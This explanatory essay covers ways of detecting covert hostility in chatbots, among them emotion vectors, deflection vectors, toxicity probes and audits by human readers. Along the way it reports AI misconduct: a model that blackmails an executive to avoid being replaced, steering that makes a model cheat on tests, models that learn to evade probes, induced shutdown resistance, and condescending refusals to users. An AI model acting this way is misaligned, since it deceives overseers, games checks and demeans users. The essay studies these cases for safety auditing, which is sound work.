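Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words, including "hostile", "contemptuous", "scornful" and "spiteful". They had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics. They banned the word itself and its synonyms, so stories about anger had to convey it through details such as a coffee mug shattering in the sink.

They then fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activity, a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word. They skipped the opening of each story, where the emotion might not be clear yet, and averaged the rest. The vector for an emotion e is

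v(e) = average activity over stories about e − average activity over stories about all the emotions.

The subtraction removes whatever the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, because those patterns had sometimes distorted the results. The result is a direction in the space of the model's possible activity. The further the activity at some point in a text lies along that direction, the higher the reading for that emotion.

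A high reading for "angry" means the model's activity resembles its activity during stories about angry people. It isn't evidence that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't address whether models have feelings.

The readings depend on meaning as well as vocabulary. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the reading for "afraid" rose with the dose, even though only that number in the message changed. Vectors for similar emotions also pointed in similar directions. A clustering program put "contemptuous", "scornful" and "hostile" in the same group as "angry", but it grouped "smug", "spiteful" and "vindictive" with "proud". Someone looking for condescension should therefore check more than the anger vector.

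Anger and contempt vectors could still miss many remarks that demean someone without resembling anything an angry or contemptuous character would say. A model that writes "They also have the right to love" about disabled people, for example, may well have high readings for compassion. At best, a contempt vector can detect demeaning text that the model represents as contemptuous.

### Whose anger it is, and what it is about

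The readings mostly reflect the passage the model is processing at that moment, so the anger vector can be active because the user is angry or because a character in a story is. Sofroniew and colleagues found one set of directions for the current speaker's emotions and another, almost unrelated set for the other speaker's. Neither set was specific to the chatbot, and they found no vector that tracked the chatbot's emotion throughout a conversation.

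A developer interested in the chatbot's replies therefore has to take readings on the replies, or at the marker just before each one. In a test with eight messages, readings at this marker correlated at 0.87 with the average readings on the reply that followed, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

Anger in a reply may also be directed at something that deserves it. One user described a mobile game whose young, low-income players spent heavily on chance-based features, and asked how to increase their engagement. The anger vector was active while the model reasoned about what was wrong with the request. In records from the model's training, the vector was also active when the model refused requests, including one to help make a product addictive to children.

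A monitor that treated all anger as hostility would flag these replies. Training that penalised the anger could do more damage. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a model without representations of negative emotions might fail to recognise situations that should cause concern.

### Steering towards hostility

A vector might be active during hostile text without affecting what the model writes. To test this, researchers add the vector to the model's activity while it works, which they call steering. A strength of 0.5 means the added vector is half as long as the model's typical activity, and a negative strength means they subtract the vector.

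Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "hostile" vector influences the model's output. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, then converted its choices into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. Steering with the "hostile" vector while the model read about an activity lowered that activity's rating by an average of 303 points. On the usual Elo scale, a drop that large means that an activity once chosen half the time against an equally rated one would be chosen about 15% of the time.

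Steering also changed the tone of the model's replies. The researchers asked the model to describe what it's like to explain complex science in simple terms, and steered it while it read the description of that activity. At a strength of 0.1, the model gave an ordinary explanation. At 0.3, it accused the user of exposing their own ignorance, and at 0.5 it called the user a "pathetic little worm".

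A politeness judge would easily flag the last two. In this example at least, adding hostility made the model openly hostile rather than covertly so. But strong steering pushes activity well outside its normal range and can disrupt the model's processing. The mild setting is more relevant to covert hostility, but one ordinary-looking reply isn't enough to show whether readers would have found its tone slightly condescending.

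Another experiment, closer to everyday chatbot use, used messages from people with unlikely beliefs, such as a painter who thought their pictures predicted disasters. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. Adding the "loving" vector made the model praise the painter's extraordinary intuition and call the ability a gift. Subtracting the "calm" vector made it swear at the painter and say they were having a mental breakdown.

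This result fits the evidence that training a model to be friendly can make it less honest. The harshness score measured unnecessary criticism and negativity, so it would have been a poor test for contempt phrased as a compliment.

### Composed text under desperation

Desperation was the clearest case of internal activity affecting behaviour without affecting tone. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. One task was to add up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. The model could admit that the task was impossible or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the kinds of list in the tests.

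Increasing the steering strength for "desperate" from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Steering away from "calm" had a similar effect, but it filled the model's reasoning with capital letters and exclamations. With "desperate", the reasoning could stay free of visible emotion, and Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes it as composed and methodical.

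So a judge of tone can miss an internal state that changes what a model does. However, the researchers had created that state artificially, and a programmer could still have caught the cheating by reading the code. To run a similar test for hostility, researchers could add a little of the "contemptuous" vector and have informed readers rate how demeaning the replies are, without telling them which came from the steered model. That would show whether contempt can also change what a model writes while its wording stays courteous.

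### What "emotion deflection" vectors represent

The ordinary vectors respond mainly to emotions that a passage expresses. To look for hidden emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a speaker has one emotion and displays another. In one example, Cameron has been counting on a promotion to help pay medical bills, but a less experienced colleague gets it. Cameron is privately desperate, according to the dialogue's introduction, but speaks calmly and generously about the colleague.

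The researchers paired each of 15 emotions with the other 14, giving 210 combinations of hidden and displayed emotion, with 100 dialogues for each. For each hidden emotion, they averaged the model's activity over the speaker's lines in all the dialogues with that emotion, then subtracted the average across emotions.

In ordinary documents, the resulting vector for anger was most active where someone said something like "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in circumstances that might well make a person angry. The researchers decided against calling it a "hidden anger" vector and named it an emotion deflection vector, because it represents an emotion that the context implies but the speaker doesn't express. The vectors for positive emotions were harder to interpret.

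Steering supported this reading. In one scene, David is furious about his wife's infidelity and a friend asks how she can help. Without steering, the model had him say he was angry enough to kill his wife, but with the anger deflection vector added, he spoke only of being hurt. In another scene, someone had threatened to murder David, but with the fear deflection vector added, he insisted he wasn't afraid of anything. Subtracting the ordinary vector for an emotion also removed that emotion from his lines, but it tended to make him sound more positive and less evasive.

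After the researchers removed the part of each deflection vector that the ordinary emotion vectors could account for, about 80% of its length remained. The deflection vectors therefore aren't simply mixtures of the calm or hurt that speakers display in place of anger.

One test involved something close to covert hostility. An early version of the model played an email assistant at a fictional company and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In some runs it blackmailed him. As it drafted the threat in measured, professional language, the anger deflection vector was much more active than the ordinary anger vector.

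Steering suggests that the anger-deflection vector doesn't drive polite threats, although it looks like a detector for them. Adding deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. If the anger-deflection vector had represented a hidden motive, adding enough of it should have made blackmail more common, as a small amount of the ordinary anger vector did. The deflection vector seems to reflect the gap between the situation and the wording.

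The anger deflection vector was also active in harmless text. It was active when the model calmly answered users who had called it useless or stupid, and when it wrote phrases such as "let me rethink this" during an impossible programming task. It was also active in response to some messages full of praise, which the researchers can't fully explain. Developers usually want a chatbot to answer insults patiently. Since the vector can be active during both a patient answer and a courteous threat, a developer can't use a high reading to determine which one the model has written.

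### A probe for hidden emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a separate probe to identify a speaker's emotion whether or not the speaker showed it. The probe chose among 15 emotions, so random guessing would have been right 6.7% of the time. The table shows its accuracy on dialogues and stories outside its training data.

| What the speaker does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shows the emotion | 71.3% |
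| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story about characters with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

The 76% accuracy on hidden emotions was measured on dialogues whose introductions stated the speaker's real emotion, so the model had already been given the answer. A chatbot's conversations have no such introduction, so the result doesn't show that a developer could detect veiled contempt in them.

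The results in the table are also suspicious, because a probe that really detected emotions should identify open ones at least as accurately as hidden ones, and this one was slightly more accurate on the hidden ones. Its accuracy was lowest on neutral topics, where the researchers had added an emotional introduction to existing everyday dialogues. In the other four cases, a language model that knew the real emotion wrote the speaker's lines. It may have left traces of that emotion in the wording, which the probe could have learned to recognise.

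When the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of natural documents, its readings were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. They suspect the probe had learned quirks of its training data. Although it did far better than chance in the laboratory, it therefore isn't good evidence that a probe can find concealed hostility in real conversations.

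### Less spite, more gloom

Sofroniew and colleagues then compared the base model, which had only learned to predict text, with the finished chatbot. They took readings just before each reply to a set of neutral and emotionally difficult messages. Later training lowered the readings for "spiteful" and "obstinate", but also for "playful" and "enthusiastic". It raised those for "brooding", "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable".

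The replies that the researchers published don't support the idea that training turned open hostility into silent resentment, even though readings of spite fell and readings of brooding rose. In two examples, the finished version had gloomier readings than the base version but answered more candidly. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version wrote that it was flattered, while the finished version wrote that the praise wasn't accurate. When another user described giving up family and friends for the chatbot, the finished version expressed its concern more directly.

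The comparison can't show what a politeness judge would do, because it covers everything Anthropic did to the model after its initial training. It also assumes that each vector means the same thing before and after. Other evidence about the model supports that assumption, but if training changed how the model represents spite, the old vector could show a drop in spite that didn't happen.

### The concealment hypothesis

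Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions may leave the underlying representations in place and teach the model to conceal them. They add that this concealment could spread to other kinds of secrecy or dishonesty. Anthropic repeats the warning in its summary.

The researchers didn't train a model with a penalty for emotional expression, so the idea that such a penalty teaches concealment is still a hypothesis. The desperation experiment makes it more plausible by showing that a strong internal representation of desperation can occur alongside calm wording, but it doesn't show that a penalty on wording would produce that combination.

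However, a penalty on angry words might weaken the internal representation that produces them, since anger in a reply usually comes with angry words. In a 2023 experiment by Wen and colleagues, a penalty based on a toxicity classifier also reduced toxicity that classifiers missed, although nobody examined the model's internal activity to see how.

A developer could test the hypothesis with the same two-copy comparison as for dialect prejudice. They would penalise angry wording in only one copy, then compare the two copies' anger readings on provocative messages. If the penalised copy wrote calmly and had lower anger readings, training would probably have reduced the anger itself. Calm wording with unchanged anger readings would support the warning.

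Higher readings for anger deflection would be ambiguous, because that vector is active whenever the model answers an insult calmly. Lower ordinary anger readings would also be ambiguous, because the penalised copy might now represent anger along a different direction. The developer would need to derive new vectors from the trained model to check for this change.

### Training against a toxicity classifier or a probe

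In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) ran roughly this kind of experiment for toxicity. They trained a model to be less toxic and then checked whether probes could still detect the remaining toxicity. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, that had no safety training, because the finished chatbot hardly ever gave toxic replies.

The model replied to toxic comments from online discussions. A text classifier scored each reply for toxicity, and replies scoring at least 0.5 counted as toxic. The researchers recorded the model's average activity while it wrote each reply and trained probes to predict from that activity whether the reply counted as toxic.

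For the main experiment, the untrained model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. In one version, the text classifier picked the least and most toxic of the five. In the others, one probe or the average of ten probes made the choice. The researchers then trained the model on these pairs using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. DPO minimises −log σ(R(w) − R(l)), the same quantity that Wen and colleagues used to fit their reward model, but it defines the score of a reply y as

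R(y) = 0.1 × log [P(y) in the model being trained / P(y) in the original model].

Training therefore makes the less toxic reply in each pair more probable relative to the more toxic one.

The researchers measured the probes' accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen toxic reply higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They built the held-out probes before the training and did not use them in it. They fitted the retrained probes afterwards, using the trained model's activity.

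| Replies chosen by | Toxicity rate after training | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training against the text classifier cut the toxicity rate by about half, from 0.23, but the remaining toxicity became harder to find inside the model. A new probe ranked a toxic reply below a non-toxic one 23% of the time, compared with about 7% after training against one probe. On its face, this supports the worry that training against a judge of text hides toxicity, and it suggests that developers could avoid the problem by training against a probe.

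Wehner and Fritz suggest that probe-based training rewards the model for keeping the features that the probe detects. That explanation is doubtful, because the probes were used only to choose between replies that the original model had already written. DPO then adjusted the probability of those replies, and no probe scored the model's internal activity during that training. The training therefore didn't directly reward the model for preserving the features or for hiding them. Training against the text classifier differed only in which replies were chosen.

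The lower AUC could have simpler causes. Training may have removed the most blatant toxicity, leaving toxic replies that were closer to the classifier's cut-off and so harder to separate from acceptable ones. Retrained probes also had fewer toxic replies to learn from, though rates of 0.11 and 0.14 are too close for this to explain much of the difference. The result could also be chance. The researchers ran each version once and describe their results as noisy. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts, so the text classifier's apparent advantage over one probe amounts to three replies.

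In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz trained the model to imitate toxic comments and added the probe's toxicity estimate to the training loss as a penalty, so training could act on the probe's score more directly. This time, training did change the model's activity to lower the score. The toxicity rate rose from 0.22 to 0.38 without the penalty and to 0.35 with it, again a difference of three replies.

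The probe used in the penalty had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 when training included no penalty, which suggests that the model had partly learned to evade it. A retrained probe reached 0.973, so the toxicity was still easy to detect, but along a slightly different direction. A developer who kept using the old probe would have underestimated how much toxicity was left. Wehner and Fritz also cite work by Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner, who found that models can learn to evade standard probes during reinforcement learning. Some other probe designs were harder to evade, including those that respond to the strongest signal in a text instead of the average.

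### Whether such a probe could detect covert toxicity

Wehner and Fritz used one text classifier throughout their study to decide which replies counted as toxic. They used it to choose the pairs in one version of the training, supply the labels for every probe and measure the final toxicity rate. A courteous put-down that scored 0.2 would have counted as harmless at every stage.

The fall from 0.23 to 0.11 therefore reflects only toxicity that the classifier could recognise. Covert toxicity may have fallen too, stayed the same or grown. The AUC doesn't show which happened either, because a high probe score for the put-down would have counted as an error even though the put-down was an insult. Wehner and Fritz chose toxicity as a test case because it is easy to detect in text, and they acknowledge that the model may still represent toxicity internally while writing non-toxic replies.

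A probe for covert hostility would need labels from informed readers. It would also need closely matched examples, such as the same compliment with and without "for a beginner", or it might detect the subjects that attract condescension instead of the condescension itself. Even with good examples, different probes might rely on different features. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on different samples of the same kind of data, and the average similarity between their directions was only 0.25, where 1 means identical.

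The developer would then have to test the probe on natural conversations, where the probe for hidden emotions failed, and again after any training that might have changed the model. Retraining the probe takes little compute, but each round needs new human labels. With those precautions, a probe could be useful in an audit, mainly for choosing which replies people should read.

### How far developers trust these tools

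Interest in reading internal activity has grown because a model's text now shows less of how it reached an answer. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey, who supervised the study of emotion vectors, says Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely. It now focuses on work that could improve safety within about 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's activity directly.

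Anthropic already monitors its deployed models using tools that translate this activity into text. According to Lindsey, these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their effectiveness and limits as poorly understood.

Lindsey cites incidents of cyberattacks on real people and systems, and of attempts to cover up forbidden actions, as reasons for this work. Investigators can often check a warning about such conduct against a record of what the model did. But to check a warning that a courteous reply is contemptuous, readers would have to judge the reply themselves, and they may not agree.

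## Testing a trained model for covert hostility

To find out whether politeness training removed hostility or only disguised it, a developer needs people to read the model's replies. Reading is slow and covert hostility is probably rare, so the choice of which replies to read matters a lot. Judges and probes can help with that choice, but neither is reliable enough to replace human readers. No published study appears to have run the whole audit described here, though researchers have tried most of its parts separately.

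The audit compares the model before and after training against the politeness judge. It also needs a control copy trained without the politeness score in its reward, as in the test proposed for dialect prejudice. All three versions answer the same prompts.

### Defining the behaviours

The auditors write down what counts as covert hostility before anyone reads a reply. One starting point is a rule in *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow written rules for their behaviour. Under this rule, an assistant should avoid "condescending, patronizing, dismissive, or judgmental language" and help without over-explaining.

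Readers need something more concrete, such as a list of behaviours with examples:

- explaining something the user has already shown they understand
- giving praise that sets a low standard for the user's group
- using sarcasm in place of an answer
- brushing aside an objection without addressing it
- hinting that a group is inferior or doesn't belong

Each behaviour also needs a harmless counterpart. In *SpecEval*, a user complains that a coworker types slowly, and the example bad reply begins "Wow, what a genius!" But when a balding professor asks the assistant to roast him, the good reply makes fun of his hair and the bad one refuses.

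Manipulation and flattery should each have a label separate from condescension, since neither has to convey contempt. If the auditors combined all three, a rise in flattery could hide a fall in contempt. Readers should also be able to mark a reply as hostile when none of the listed labels fits.

### Prompts that invite irritation or disagreement

The auditors need situations in which a person might lose patience, such as when a user rejects a correct answer or misunderstands the same explanation three times, because almost any chatbot will be civil to a pleasant user with an easy question. They also need requests for put-downs and slogans, where a veiled insult could please the user and still get past the politeness judge.

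Some reactions appear only after several messages. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in five-message conversations. The user began with a neutral request, then became frustrated, insulting and finally abusive while still wanting help with the same task. Each model had 48 of these conversations, in English or Chinese. No model refused outright to continue after any of the first three messages. Four of the 384 replies to the fourth message were outright refusals, as were 62 of the 384 replies to the fifth, so a test that stopped at the first insult would have found none.

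The study recorded whether the models withdrew, kept helping or objected to the user's tone, but not whether they were contemptuous. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended half its conversations, typically with a short remark such as "I will leave the conversation here." Anyone looking for covert hostility would have to judge whether such a remark was dignified or dismissive.

The prompts should also cover subjects that the training didn't, because a developer can't rule out unexpected side effects by reading the training data. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, automatically produced 6,575 small training datasets that looked ordinary but gave a model an unexpected behaviour, such as resisting shutdown. When machine-learning researchers looked at 64 of the datasets, they predicted the behaviour correctly in 63% of trials, compared with 50%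 for guessing. The datasets came from a deliberate search for side effects, so they don't show how common such effects are in ordinary training.

Provocative prompts are good for finding hostility but poor for estimating how often users would encounter it. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) estimated that users insulted, threatened or improperly pressured chatbots in 0.90% of messages in a large collection of English conversations from 2023. Many of those users were testing the models, so the rate in everyday use may differ. Suppose 1% of messages are abusive, and a model is covertly hostile in 5% of its replies to those and 0.1% of its other replies. It would then be covertly hostile in about 0.15% of all replies. An audit therefore needs ordinary prompts as well, and should report the results for each set separately.

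### Changing only the user's apparent identity

A model may be respectful to one person and condescending to another who asks the same question. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions along with a short biography of the user. Claude Opus refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated user who wasn't a native English speaker, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography.

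The researchers read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1% for highly educated users. Some of it was open mockery, such as an imitation of the user's supposed accent. The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were exaggerated, which may have inflated the result. They checked only refusals for condescension, so they would have missed it in ordinary answers.

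More realistic differences can be subtler. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B for career advice on behalf of users who differed only in age, gender and immigration status. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used more hedging words, such as "might", with younger men. They counted words from fixed lists, a method that can't distinguish tactful caution from a low opinion of the user.

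The auditors should write each request in several versions that differ only in the user's apparent identity, and one version should give no identity. Some versions can signal identity through dialect instead of naming a group, as in matched-guise testing. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen3 were highly sensitive to a user's ethnicity and gender in every application it studied, including medical advice.

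Readers first label each reply on its own, with the user's message visible. Other readers then compare pairs of replies, without seeing the users' identities, and say which reply is more condescending. Eight identities make 28 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold one or two would be expected to look significant by chance, so the auditors should choose the main comparisons in advance.

### Selecting replies and hiding their source

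The politeness judge used in training scores the replies from all three versions, with the same pass mark for each. Auditors then read mostly replies that passed, because any covert hostility the judge missed will be in those. They also read a smaller random sample of rejected replies, which they need to calculate what share of all hostile replies the judge passes.

The auditors shuffle the replies and remove the names of the models. Style can still reveal which model wrote a reply, for instance if the trained version always thanks the user. After labeling the replies, readers should guess which version wrote each one. If they are right much more often than chance, the auditors should treat the readers' labels with caution. The auditors also mix in a few replies with well-established labels to help measure the readers' mistakes.

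Other judges can pick out additional replies for people to read, but they should have played no part in training, because the model may have learned to exploit the judge it was trained against. Ye and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by using one judge during their search, then rescoring the results with stronger models that the search had never used. Since unrelated judges can still make the same mistakes, people also need to read a random sample of replies that no judge flagged.

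### Who should read the replies

Some of the readers should belong to the groups that the replies might demean. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), three members of the relevant group and three outsiders labeled each of 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts.

Outsiders called more posts toxic overall, but they were more likely to miss harm that Asian readers saw in posts about Asians. Recruiting members of a group can therefore prevent false accusations of hostility as well as catch hostility that outsiders miss.

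Readers' beliefs matter as well as their identities. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found that people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A panel with many such readers would miss real contempt while penalising a dialect, so the auditors should know something about their readers' attitudes before they average the labels.

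As with microaggressions, the auditors should keep every reader's label. They could report how many replies most readers from the relevant group found contemptuous, and how many at least one of those readers found contemptuous. If both counts rise after training, the conclusion that contempt increased doesn't depend on how many readers have to agree.

### Toxicity that depends on context

Readers should see the whole conversation, since a simple explanation is condescending only if the user didn't need one.

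Suvarna and colleagues added machine-written comments before and after many of their posts. This added context made some harmless posts seem toxic and some toxic ones seem harmless. It also made the posts harder for automated tools to assess. Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with readers from the relevant group on 69.2% of the full test set but only 65.2% of the posts with added context.

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Redefining Toxicity*, go further and define toxic speech by its effect, as speech that causes stress by violating the moral and social norms of the setting. By this definition, an obscene insult in Chinese isn't toxic to someone who can't read Chinese, but a flirtatious joke can be toxic even if the speaker means it as a compliment.

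They measured the effect of a Reddit post from the comments that people wrote in response:

toxicity score = negative comments ÷ all comments

The data were about 400,000 posts from a Reddit community that encourages African American English. A post counted as toxic if its score was at least 0.5. Black American annotators labeled 273 comments as a test. To label the rest, the researchers chose the language model that best matched the annotators.

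The researchers then trained Llama 3 70B to predict how the community would respond to a post, and used the tone of the predicted comments to decide whether the post was toxic. This method reached an F1 of 69 out of 100, compared with 34 for OpenAI's moderation tool and 33 for Perspective API. A much smaller model trained to predict the score directly reached 59, so learning this community's reactions seems to account for a good part of the improvement.

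The comparison favours the new method, because the standard tools weren't designed to predict disapproval. Disapproval is also a poor measure of contempt. For example, every standard tool passed the post "Employees shouldn't be paid proportionally to profit," a politely expressed but unpopular opinion that drew only negative comments. Similarly, one user may be annoyed when a chatbot correctly points out an error, while another may accept a condescending answer without complaint. An annoyed response is a good reason to have someone read the conversation, but it isn't enough to label the chatbot's reply hostile.

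### How well judges detect "hidden intentions"

In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested whether language models could do this kind of reading. They use "hidden intentions" to mean covert patterns in a model's answers that steer what users think or do, and they don't try to establish that the model has a plan. Their ten categories include emotional manipulation, false authority and concealed advertising.

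The researchers used two small models to write answers to 4,000 prompts, half of which triggered one of the ten behaviours. In one setup, the model made users feel guilty when they were emotionally vulnerable about food, but answered other questions normally. Three people checked a tenth of the answers without knowing the intended labels. Their majority verdict matched the intended label in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the category.

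In the three conditions, the judges knew which behaviour to look for, had descriptions of all ten behaviours, or had only a general instruction to look for manipulation. The table gives the share of harmless answers they flagged, followed by the share of manipulative answers they missed.

| Judge | Told which behaviour | Told all ten | General instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10%, 12% | 29%, 9% | 19%, 20% |
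| GPT-5.4 | 11%, 18% | 21%, 18% | 10%, 27% |
| o3 | 10%, 22% | 13%, 33% | 3%, 52% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15%, 7% | – | 66%, 2% |

With only a general instruction, o3 missed half of the manipulation, while Claude Opus 4 caught nearly all of it but also flagged two thirds of the harmless answers. Asking about a specific behaviour worked better overall. That supports asking a judge about each hostile behaviour separately, but false alarms would then add up. If a judge answered ten questions, each with a 10% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent, it would flag 65% of harmless replies at least once.

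The test was easier than a real audit in most ways, because each answer was a single message with an obvious example of one behaviour. The general instruction may have made the judges look worse than they were, since an answer could contain a different kind of manipulation from the one on its label. Stronger models have come out since, but GPT-5.4 did not consistently improve on the older GPT-4.1, so a newer judge isn't necessarily a better detector.

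### How many replies are enough

If people read 300 independent replies and find no covert hostility, they can rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, because a true rate of 1% would produce this result only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). A rate of 0.5% would still be quite plausible. In general, if none of n replies is hostile, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n, so lowering it to 0.1% would require reading about 3,000 replies.

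Four of the models Guey and colleagues tested never ended a conversation for good in their 48 final replies. By the same calculation, their true rates of doing so under those conditions could still be as high as 6%.

These limits assume that readers recognise every hostile reply. If readers catch only 80%, the limit from 300 replies rises from about 1% to 1.25%. The limits also assume that the replies are independent. Thirty answers to each of ten prompts are less informative than answers to 300 different prompts, because a model that is civil in one answer to a prompt will probably be civil in the others.

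An overall sample can easily miss hostility that appears only in certain conversations. Suppose one prompt in twenty is a request for a put-down, and the model shows covert hostility in 10% of its replies to those and nowhere else. A mixed sample of 300 would contain about 15 such requests, and the chance that none of the replies to them was hostile would be 21%. Each important type of prompt therefore needs its own sample.

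Comparing two versions of a model requires reading even more replies. In the earlier invented example of escape, hostile replies that passed the judge rose from 40 to 60 per 1,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the auditors would need about 1,900 replies from each version. To detect an increase from 5 to 10 per 1,000, they would need about 4,700 from each.

### What a judge's flags are worth

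Counting the replies a judge flags can greatly overstate covert hostility when it is rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 replies are covertly hostile, and a judge catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the others. It would flag about 540 replies, of which only 40 are covertly hostile.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covertly hostile | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not hostile | 498 | 9,452 | 9,950 |

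Only 40 of the 538 flagged replies are hostile, so the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is about 7%. In general,

precision = (recall × rate) ÷ [recall × rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − rate)],

where recall is the share of hostile replies caught and rate is the share of all replies that are hostile. To reach a precision of 50% in this example, the judge would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%.

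Srivastav and colleagues used the same formula to show why results from balanced tests can mislead. When half the answers were manipulative, 82% of GPT-4.1's flags for excessive caution were correct. It caught 99% of the overcautious answers but also flagged 24% of the harmless ones. If only 5% of answers had been overcautious, about 18% of its flags would have been correct.

Low precision also makes comparisons between versions of the model unreliable. If training made replies sound gentler and the false-alarm rate fell from 5% to 4%, the judge would flag about 100 fewer replies. The example contains only half that many hostile replies, so total flags could fall even if hostility had doubled.

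People can correct the count by reading the flagged replies. Zeng and colleagues did something similar when they estimated how often users mistreat chatbots. Their detectors flagged 3.00% of messages, but many of the flags were wrong. For one word list, meant to detect hatred of particular groups, only 1.3% of the flags were right. The corrected estimate was 0.90% of messages.

Auditors who read only the flagged replies would not see the hostile ones the judge missed. When Zeng and colleagues checked 29 unflagged messages, they found four missed cases, though they used a broader definition of mistreatment. In the invented example, ten hostile replies remain among the 9,462 that the judge didn't flag. If people read 300 of these at random and found none, up to 94 could still be hostile. That is more than the 50 hostile replies in the whole set, so a small check of the unflagged replies can't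 prove that the judge missed few.

### Bluntness, dialect and justified criticism

Readers can also mistake harmless replies for contempt. The reply "No, that proof is wrong. Step three divides by zero" is blunt, but it criticises the work and gives a reason. Adding "as most people would have noticed" would insult the person.

If readers mistake tone for contempt, auditors can draw the wrong conclusion about training. For example, readers might label 50 blunt replies contemptuous before training. A politeness judge penalises bluntness, so most of those replies disappear, and the audit shows a large fall in contempt that never happened. It can also show a false rise if readers find effusive courtesy insincere and label it condescending.

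Sycophancy research has a related problem, because standard measures of sycophancy partly respond to considerate disagreement. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took comments telling people they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them to acknowledge the other person's point of view. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the new versions scored higher on the standard measures. When 200 people compared original and rewritten versions of a selection of comments, they rated the rewritten human comments an average of 1.50 points higher on a seven-point scale.

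The auditors can test their own measure in the same way, by writing one criticism in plain, warm and belittling versions and mixing these with the model's replies. Readers should mark only the belittling version as contemptuous. If they often mark the plain one too, the auditors need to revise the readers' instructions before the audit begins.

The auditors also need to check whether the advice itself has changed. Isley and colleagues found that telling Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive made its moral judgments more favourable to the user. A trained model could seem less contemptuous partly because it had stopped telling people they were wrong.

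Dialect causes similar mistakes. Berezin and colleagues found posts that drew no negative comments from the community but that all the standard tools labeled toxic. These included affectionate jokes in African American English and expressions of pride in being Black. About 62% of these wrongly flagged posts contained profanity, compared with 4% of the posts that the tools wrongly labeled non-toxic. If a chatbot replies in a user's dialect, people who know that dialect should judge its replies, because others may mistake an ordinary joke for an insult.

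### Removal, concentration or escape

The auditors should decide which results would count as each outcome before they see the labels. They need to measure how often the model's replies are hostile, how often they are hostile and still pass the judge, and what share of the hostile replies pass.

| Outcome | All hostile replies | Hostile replies that passed | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Almost none | Almost none | Too few to measure |
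| Concentration | Fall | Do not rise | Rises |
| Escape | May fall or rise | Rise | Usually rises |

No sample can prove that training has eliminated hostility. A developer could set a limit on the rate of hostile replies, such as 0.1%, and claim removal only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below that limit for every important type of prompt. If hostile replies that pass the politeness judge and those that fail it both become less common, but the share that passes stays the same, training has reduced hostility without making the remaining hostility more covert.

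As in the experiments with safety judges, escape requires an increase in passed hostile replies too large to plausibly be due to chance. Ye and colleagues counted a behaviour as a side effect only if its rate after training was above the 95% confidence interval for the original model. That is a reasonable first check, but it ignores uncertainty about the trained model's rate, which a confidence interval for the difference between the two rates takes into account. If that interval includes both a substantial fall and a substantial rise, the audit hasn't distinguished concentration from escape, and people need to read more replies.

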